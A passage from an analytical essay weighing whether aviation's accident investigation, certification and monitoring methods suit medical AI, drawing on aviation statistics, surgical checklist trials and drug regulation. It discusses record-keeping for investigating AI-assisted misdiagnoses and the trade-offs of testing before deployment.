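HSSIB can do this whether or not a scribe is legally a medical device, because its remit depends on harm to patients. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that, under guidance the MHRA issued in August, software that only transcribes speech is not a device, while software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be. The article adds that a supplier can avoid regulation by describing its product as a passive transcriber.

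### American proposals

HealthExec's *3 strategies healthcare can copy from aviation to refine medical AI* describes the Health AI Safety Board that Bondi-Kelly and colleagues proposed. The board would publish its findings, which the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission could use when making rules. Congress could keep certain reports out of certain lawsuits, as it did for the NTSB.

The proposed board would also check AI systems for legal and ethical compliance and advise public and private insurers on which ones to pay for, and it might be part of an existing regulator. These duties would undermine the independence that makes the NTSB useful. If the board had advised insurers to pay for a sepsis alert that later failed, it would have to investigate its own advice. Hospitals would also have reason to be guarded with investigators whose colleagues checked their compliance. A board that only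 investigated would be closer to aviation's model, and the FDA could keep the other work.

Two bills in Congress would have created a National Patient Safety Board for all of health care. The 2022 bill would have made the board an independent federal agency, according to *House Bill Establishes Federal Agency Dedicated to Patient Safety* by the Jewish Healthcare Foundation, a supporter. The 2024 bill would have placed it inside the health department, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Calls for National Patient Safety Board reemerge*. A non-punitive research team would have studied the causes of errors and used AI to anticipate them, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA endorses legislation to establish a National Patient Safety Board* (2024).

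The House referred the second bill to two committees in March 2024 (LegiScan, *National Patient Safety Board Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill got no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Such a board could duplicate the work of the FDA and of the patient safety organisations that already analyse confidential reports. Putting it in the health department would also make it less independent, because that department includes the FDA and runs Medicare.

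The number of cases is a bigger difficulty. The Jewish Healthcare Foundation cites an estimate of more than 250,000 deaths a year from preventable medical harm in the United States. Researchers dispute that estimate, but investigating even a tenth of those deaths would mean 25,000 cases a year. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. A medical board would have to choose a few informative cases, as HSSIB does, and leave hospitals to investigate the rest.

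### Records for a missed diagnosis

Consider an invented case. A man has a chest X-ray in March. Image-reading software marks nothing, and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. In November doctors diagnose lung cancer, and a faint spot is visible on the March image. An investigator would need five records to explain the miss. Practice varies between hospitals, but the typical gaps look something like this:

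| Record | What it could reveal | Aircraft equivalent | What a hospital usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an update or a new threshold mattered | Part numbers and maintenance records | Often only the supplier's records |
| Input | Whether the software received the whole image | Recorded sensor readings | The original image, but not always the copy that the software analysed |
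| Output | Whether the software detected the spot | Recorded autopilot modes and commands | Marks saved with the image, but often not scores below the threshold |
| What the radiologist saw | Whether a mark appeared, and when | Recorded warnings, but no picture of the displays | A log of who opened the scan, but rarely what was on the screen |
| What the radiologist did | Whether they considered the spot and dismissed it | Control movements and conversation | The signed report, but seldom earlier drafts |

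The missing score could change the conclusion. Suppose the software gave the spot a score of 0.48 out of 1. In February, the hospital had raised the threshold for displaying a mark from 0.45 to 0.50 to reduce false alarms, so the software detected the cancer but didn't display the mark. With only the final image, an investigator would conclude that the model had missed the spot, and might recommend retraining a model that had worked.

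Errors by medical AI can be easier to reproduce than aircraft accidents. An investigator who has the exact version, settings and input can rerun an image reader in seconds to see whether it produces the same result. They can also change one thing at a time, for example by restoring a cropped edge of the image. Language models' errors are harder to reproduce because many models generate text partly at random, so the hospital has to save the original answer. To protect patients' privacy, suppliers of AI scribes often delete the audio soon after the scribe writes the note, and then nobody can check the note against what the patient said.

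The records would also have to last much longer than an aircraft's. A flight recorder can overwrite data after 25 hours because people know at once when an aircraft has crashed. The man with lung cancer waited eight months for his diagnosis, and many patients wait years. The supplier would therefore need to keep a working copy of every version it has released.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for an alert that uses numerical data. A hospital that scored 500 patients every 15 minutes would produce 48,000 scores a day. If each score and its inputs took one kilobyte, a year of records would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Images take far more space, but hospitals already store them.

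Clinicians may object more strongly to a log of everything they looked at and for how long. Pilots have similar worries, and their unions have opposed the cameras that the NTSB has wanted for more than 20 years to record cockpit displays. A hospital could follow the rules for cockpit voice recordings, keeping the detailed log sealed unless there is an investigation and barring managers from using it to judge performance. The model's version, settings and output should stay in the patient's ordinary record because they are facts about the patient's care.

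Some of the evidence may also be abroad. When a French-designed aircraft crashes in the United States, Annex 13 entitles France to take part in the investigation, and French investigators can bring engineers from Airbus. Medicine has no equivalent treaty. If an American company's software misses a cancer in England, HSSIB's powers may not extend to the company's servers, so hospitals should require suppliers to cooperate with investigations as a condition of purchase.

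### Harm without an accident

Even complete records may not explain harm that is visible only across many patients. Suppose a model detects a disease in 75% of the patients who have it from one ethnic minority, and in 90% of all others who have it. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, 100 of them from the minority, the model misses 25 of the 100 and 90 of the other 900. At the majority's rate it would have missed ten of the 100, so the minority has 15 extra missed diagnoses. An investigator who examined any one of the 25 would probably find a difficult case that both the software and a doctor had missed. The unfairness appears only when the investigator compares the two groups' miss rates, 25% and 10%, because the model's overall sensitivity of 88.5% is close to the majority's 90%.

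Software that sorts patients by urgency can spread harm even more thinly, by making thousands of people wait slightly longer. Some will get worse during the wait, but their records will show an ordinary delay. Conventional software can also cause hidden delays. HSSIB's *News, events and blog* reports its October 2026 warning that England's electronic referral service could remove patients from hospitals' worklists without alerting anyone.

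An investigator of medical AI must therefore be able to start from a statistical warning, without waiting for a death. HSSIB can already do this, because its remit includes incidents that might affect patient safety, and it began the scribe investigation because of a general concern. The NTSB also carries out safety studies that cover many events. Either body would need to know how many patients the software had assessed and have results from comparable hospitals, which a crash investigator can often do without.

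Rerunning old cases through the previous version of a model can show which patients an update affected. If an update lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the model will miss 150 of 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100. The previous version would have flagged at least a third of the 150, but the patients' records alone don't show which ones. Running the previous version on all 150 would identify them, and the hospital could tell them that the update had probably contributed to their missed diagnosis. Running both versions on everyone the new one had cleared would be more urgent, because some of those patients may have the disease and not know it yet. Doctors could start by re-examining the patients on whom the two versions disagreed.

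## Whether the argument from aviation to medicine holds

The case for copying aviation depends on the four premises set out at the start: flying became very safe, aviation's methods helped make it so, those methods suit machine-learning software used on patients, and health care can support them.

### How safe flying became

Between 1968 and 1977, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. By 2018 to 2022, the rate had fallen by a factor of about 39, to one death for every 13.7 million boardings. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated these rates, according to MIT News' *Study*.

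Airline safety figures vary a great deal from year to year. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, 2025 had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died, about twice the five-year average. The Air India crash in June and the Washington collision accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths. The earlier figure of 25,000 years of daily flying would be about 16,000 years if calculated from 2025 alone, and about 46,000 from 2024 alone. The longer trend is more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

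The overall accident rate, which includes mostly non-fatal accidents, has hardly fallen. IATA gives an average of 1.31 accidents per million flights over ten years and 1.27 over the last five. This is partly because an event that causes more than $1 million in damage counts as an accident, and nobody has adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005.

Only airlines have this record, and mainly those in richer countries. In Barnett and Reig Torra's least safe group of countries, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group. Private flying and small charters in the United States had 314 fatal accidents in the 2007 financial year, when airlines were averaging about two a year. The FAA oversees both, but it requires much less of a private pilot in a light aircraft than of an airline.

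### Better aircraft or better oversight?

Aircraft manufacturers credit technology with much of the improvement in safety. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays, better navigation and terrain warnings. The fourth, from 1988, has computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits of speed and angle. In the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. The rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower in the third generation than in the second.

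Comparing two generations of jets over the same ten years removes some of the effect of better training and air traffic control, because both improved for everyone. Some of the effect may remain, since older jets may fly for poorer airlines. Airbus has a commercial interest in the result because its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. It also places the 737 MAX in the third generation, so two crashes that followed a failure of certification raise that generation's accident rate and make the newer technology look safer.

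The effects of technology and regulation are hard to separate. Airlines would have bought more reliable engines without regulation, because engine failures cost them money. By contrast, the FAA first required terrain warnings after TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, and in 2000 it ordered US airlines to fit a better version that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. By early 2008, about 95% of the world's commercial jets had this equipment, and none with a working set had yet flown into the ground by mistake, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

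Monitoring then helped keep the warnings useful. Airlines' pooled data and reports showed that the equipment sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore it. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how analysts identified the causes, the industry made two changes, and reports of nuisance warnings then fell. A hospital whose sepsis alert goes off too often has much the same problem.

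Regional differences also suggest that safety depends on more than the aircraft. Airlines around the world fly many of the same jets, yet over five years African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, compared with 1.16 in Europe. Oversight may explain part of this gap, but so may runways, weather, older aircraft and money. Differences in accident investigation don't fully explain the gap. Countries in Africa completed 19% of the accident reports required of them, but the former Soviet states completed 81%, the highest share of any region, and still had a worse accident record than Europe.

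### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The most ambitious attempt to calculate what organised safety work achieved comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group of US agencies, manufacturers, airlines and unions. It formed in 1997, after 13 major accidents in 30 months had killed 841 people. Its goal, set by a White House commission, was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

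Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007):

1. The team listed past accidents that had killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and scored each for severity.
2. Specialists reconstructed well-documented accidents event by event and proposed ways to prevent them. They produced 106 ideas for crashes into terrain and 292 for loss of control.
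3. Other specialists discarded ideas that were too weak, slow or expensive and combined the rest, eventually into 65 projects.
4. Analysts estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, and tracked how far airlines had put it into practice.

Suppose that past accidents add up to ten full planeloads of deaths, four of them from crashes into terrain. If the analysts judge that a warning system would prevent 75% of those crashes, and 80% of aircraft have it, the project removes 4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.4 planeloads, or 24% of the total risk. (The unit is real. Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) equates 65 accidents with 13.9 full planeloads.)

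By this method, the projects had removed an estimated 73% of the risk by the end of the 2007 financial year. The estimate is based on how the measures would have affected past accidents, not on a count of accidents prevented. The experts who estimated the benefits came from the organisations that had chosen the measures.

Measured results for roughly the same decade are available from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Performance and Accountability Report*, from the department's summary *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* and from the FAA. They differ widely:

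| What fell | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per departure | 57% | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| Fatal accidents | 63% | *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* |
| Modelled risk from past types of accident | 73% | AeroSafety World |
| Fatality risk, 1998 to 2008 | 83% | FAA |
| Average deaths per year, from 266 to 28 | 89% | Calculated from *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* |

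After the accident rate missed its target, the FAA replaced it with deaths per 100 million people on board, a measure defined in *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008). The agency had a good reason, because the old measure counted an accident that killed one person the same as one that killed hundreds. Even so, anyone evaluating medical AI should choose the measure before seeing the results.

None of these declines shows how much the team achieved. The starting years were unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. Fatal accidents fell from about 18 in three years to about six, and counts this small are compatible with a true decline of anywhere from 12% to 89%. Worldwide risk had also been halving every decade since the 1960s, so the team can be credited at most with any decline beyond that trend.

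The team nonetheless sometimes gets too much credit. The citation for a 2008 aviation prize, quoted in Aviation Week's *CAE to Invest C$174 in Project Falcon*, honours the team for reducing the risk of a fatal accident by 83%. The FAA attributes the same 83% to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, which is more defensible. Aviation's safety system probably produced a real share of the reduction, because for specific hazards, such as terrain, investigators found a cause, regulators required a remedy and the crashes nearly stopped. Nobody has shown how large that share was.

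### How flying differs from medicine

Patients differ from one another far more than aircraft of the same type, which all match one approved design. Patients also make their own choices, as Ong and colleagues point out, and may refuse a treatment or stop taking a drug. Type approval is therefore weaker in medicine, because good results at one hospital are limited evidence of how a product will perform at another. However, aviation already approves automatic landing in two steps, first the equipment and then each airline's use of it. Health care could similarly combine national approval of a product with a local test at each hospital.

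Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, while hundreds of companies make AI medical devices and some hospitals build their own models. No regulator could negotiate a detailed certification plan with every developer, as the FAA does with Boeing. But use is more concentrated than supply. One company's sepsis model, for example, reached hundreds of American hospitals. A regulator could save its closest scrutiny for products that affect many patients or could seriously harm a few.

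An airliner crash is also impossible to overlook, and a run of crashes led to the creation of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Ouyang cites a World Health Organization report that one in ten hospital patients in rich countries is harmed by their care. Medical care injures far more people than flying does but causes much less public alarm, because the harm is spread among millions of people who were already ill. This hampers accident investigation most, because an event has to be noticed before anyone can investigate it.

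Counting can reveal this kind of harm. In 2001 a public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died after heart surgery in Bristol, England, over about four years than would have died at a typical unit. The scandal helped persuade British heart surgeons to publish their death rates. Regulators could publish comparable results for AI products, which would put some of the same pressure on suppliers.

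Doctors, unlike pilots, don't risk their own lives when they ignore a fault. Voluntary reporting and respect for operating limits both rely partly on self-preservation, so they are weaker in medicine. Aviation also depends on reports from mechanics and air traffic controllers, who don't fly on the aircraft they affect. This only partly answers the objection, because mechanics send NASA very few reports. Most doctors care a great deal about their patients, but a busy one also needs time to file a report and some sign that it will lead to a change.

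The most serious difference may be in financial incentives. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year, by cutting the average cost of accidents from $90 per flight to $32. Airlines therefore had a financial reason to take part. Hospitals may have the opposite incentive. *Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) found that a US hospital group earned about $39,000 more from a privately insured surgical patient with complications than from one without.

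Hospitals have little incentive to do routine monitoring or pool their data, because both cost them money and mostly benefit other people. The obvious remedy is for insurers or governments to pay. American clinics perform roughly 40 million mammograms a year, so a levy of ten cents on each would raise about $4 million a year, enough to run a small monitoring centre.

Software also changes much faster than aircraft. An airliner design can stay in service for 40 years, so engineers have time to learn whether their assumptions were right. A supplier may replace an AI model before a hospital has finished testing it, so approval and a good service record provide less assurance. But software can build up service experience very quickly. If 1,000 clinics each used an image reader on 100 scans a day, it would read 36.5 million scans in a year, nearly the number of flights the world's airlines made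 in 2025. Regulators could learn a lot from that experience if the version stayed fixed and somebody recorded the outcomes.

### What happened when hospitals copied checklists

Examining what medicine has already borrowed from aviation tests the argument more directly than listing the differences between the two fields. The best-known example is the surgical safety checklist. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, the team stops to confirm points such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of instruments.

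*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results from eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Ontario then introduced checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before the checklists were introduced with 106,370 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but the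 data rule out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

The design of the studies accounts for some of the difference. Neither had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed to the results. In the eight-hospital study, staff also knew researchers were collecting data. Several of its hospitals were in poorer countries and had more deaths to prevent. Among the hospitals in richer countries, the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

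The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had volunteered. Each had a local team that taught colleagues how to use the list, and researchers measured whether staff carried out six safety steps. Even then, teams completed all six in only 57% of operations, up from 34%. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But Lucian Leape, a leading American patient-safety researcher, suggested in an accompanying editorial that many surgical teams had not really been using it.

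A Norwegian trial supports the view that checklists can work. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and provided training in each. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

US veterans' hospitals copied more from aviation. Their programme drew on crew resource management, in which airlines teach crews to share information and challenge one another. Each hospital spent about two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. Coaches followed up by telephone for a year, and the teams used checklists to guide briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards.

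*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) found that annual surgical mortality fell 18% at 74 trained hospitals and 7% at 34 that had not yet trained. Mortality fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. But the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups finished at 14, so some of the trained hospitals' extra improvement may have been a return to normal from an unusually bad starting point. The hospitals were also not randomly assigned to training, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

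A cockpit checklist is one part of a system in which airlines write standard procedures, train crews to follow them and regularly test whether they do. A hospital that copies only the checklist can end up with a form that staff complete from memory. The same could easily happen with AI if a regulator required doctors to tick a box marked "AI output reviewed". Hospitals would soon report nearly perfect compliance, but those figures would not show whether doctors were catching more errors.

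### Too much aviation, or too little?

In 2011 the BMJ, a British medical journal, asked two anaesthetists whether medicine had gone too far in borrowing ideas from aviation. James Rogers argued that it had, because patients and their treatment are more complicated and less predictable than flights, so methods that suit a cockpit may not suit a hospital. David Gaba, who pioneered simulation training in medicine, argued that it had not gone far enough. He accepted that the fields differ, but thought that health care had adopted individual techniques without much of the organisation that made them effective.

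The Ontario results, published three years later, can be read in support of either Rogers or Gaba. Rogers could argue that a well-known practice borrowed from aviation had made little difference across a large health system. Gaba could answer that Ontario had adopted only the checklist itself. The Norwegian and veterans' results favour Gaba, because hospitals that also trained their staff appeared to do better. These results don't settle whether the argument holds for AI, though, because checklists and teamwork address the behaviour of people, who are fairly similar in cockpits and operating rooms. Certification addresses the behaviour of equipment, and learned software resembles an autopilot much less than a surgeon resembles a pilot.

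### Regulating software like a drug

Some researchers prefer a model from within medicine, the oversight of drugs. In *Regulation of Predictive Analytics in Medicine* (2019), Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe argued that advanced algorithms should meet standards of clinical benefit like those for drugs. Embi (2021) proposed "algorithmovigilance", a counterpart to the monitoring of drugs for side effects.

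A drug company normally tests a new medicine on a few people for safety, then on more people to find a dose, and finally in large trials that assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. Regulators weigh the measured benefits against the harms and keep collecting reports after approval. This approach is well suited to the problem of wrong predictions by medical AI because it accepts that patients vary and that a useful product will harm some of them, and because it compares the product with current care, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

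Measuring patient outcomes also guards against assuming that an improvement in diagnostic accuracy helps patients live longer. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that they increased deaths. The trial randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to one of two drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months' follow-up, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo. Similarly, evidence that a medical AI model improves diagnostic accuracy does not establish whether its use helps patients live longer.

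The drug model is weaker at dealing with faults and changes. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a sepsis alert depends on the local threshold, the laboratory connection and the nurse who answers it. A successful trial of one version also provides little evidence about an update, which may contain a programming mistake.

Drug monitoring can also miss harm that looks like ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. The decisive evidence came from a randomised trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel growths, which found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few doctors would blame a painkiller for one patient's heart attack or an AI image reader for one missed cancer.

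For software that influences treatment, randomised trials are a better basis for approval than any of aviation's certification methods. Aviation's methods are more useful once the software is in use, especially for tracking versions, correcting faults quickly and investigating failures. The two approaches conflict mainly because both require regulators' time and developers' money.

### The cost of waiting

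Testing a useful tool delays patients' access to it. Economists have made this complaint about drug approval since the 1970s, and it applies more strongly to aviation's methods, because aviation authorities still have no agreed way to approve machine-learning software for their most critical uses.

Whether caution leads to more deaths depends largely on how many new tools work. Suppose a health service is offered ten alerts. Six would each prevent ten deaths a year and four would each cause ten, but nobody knows which are which. Installing all ten prevents a net 20 deaths a year, or 100 over five years. Testing them for a year and then installing only the good ones prevents 60 a year for the remaining four years, or 240. If nine of the ten were good, however, installing them all would prevent 400 deaths and testing first only 360.

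The comparison also depends on how long the product is used. If suppliers replaced the alerts after 18 months and the evidence did not carry over, each policy would prevent 30 deaths when six in ten alerts are good. A long trial of a short-lived product is not worthwhile unless regulators can apply what they learn to the next version.

A health service can reduce the harm caused by waiting if it runs the trial during the first year of use. It could install the alerts at half its hospitals, chosen at random, and compare the two halves. If nine in ten alerts are good, this would prevent 40 deaths in the first year and 360 in the next four, the same total of 400 as installing everything at once. If six in ten are good, it would prevent 250, which is better than either alternative. The example assumes that a year is long enough to identify the harmful alerts, which may not be true for screening,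 where outcomes take longer to appear.

Too few AI products have been through outcome trials for anyone to know whether the true proportion is closer to six in ten or nine in ten. That uncertainty is a reason to run such trials, but it doesn't justify keeping a low-risk tool out of use until a trial is complete.

In 2005 the FAA decided not to require separate safety seats for children under two, who may travel on a parent's lap, because of the rule's likely effects outside aviation. The seats would protect a few children in crashes, but parents would have to buy another ticket, and the FAA expected some families to drive instead. Because driving is much more dangerous than flying, the rule would probably have killed more people than it saved.
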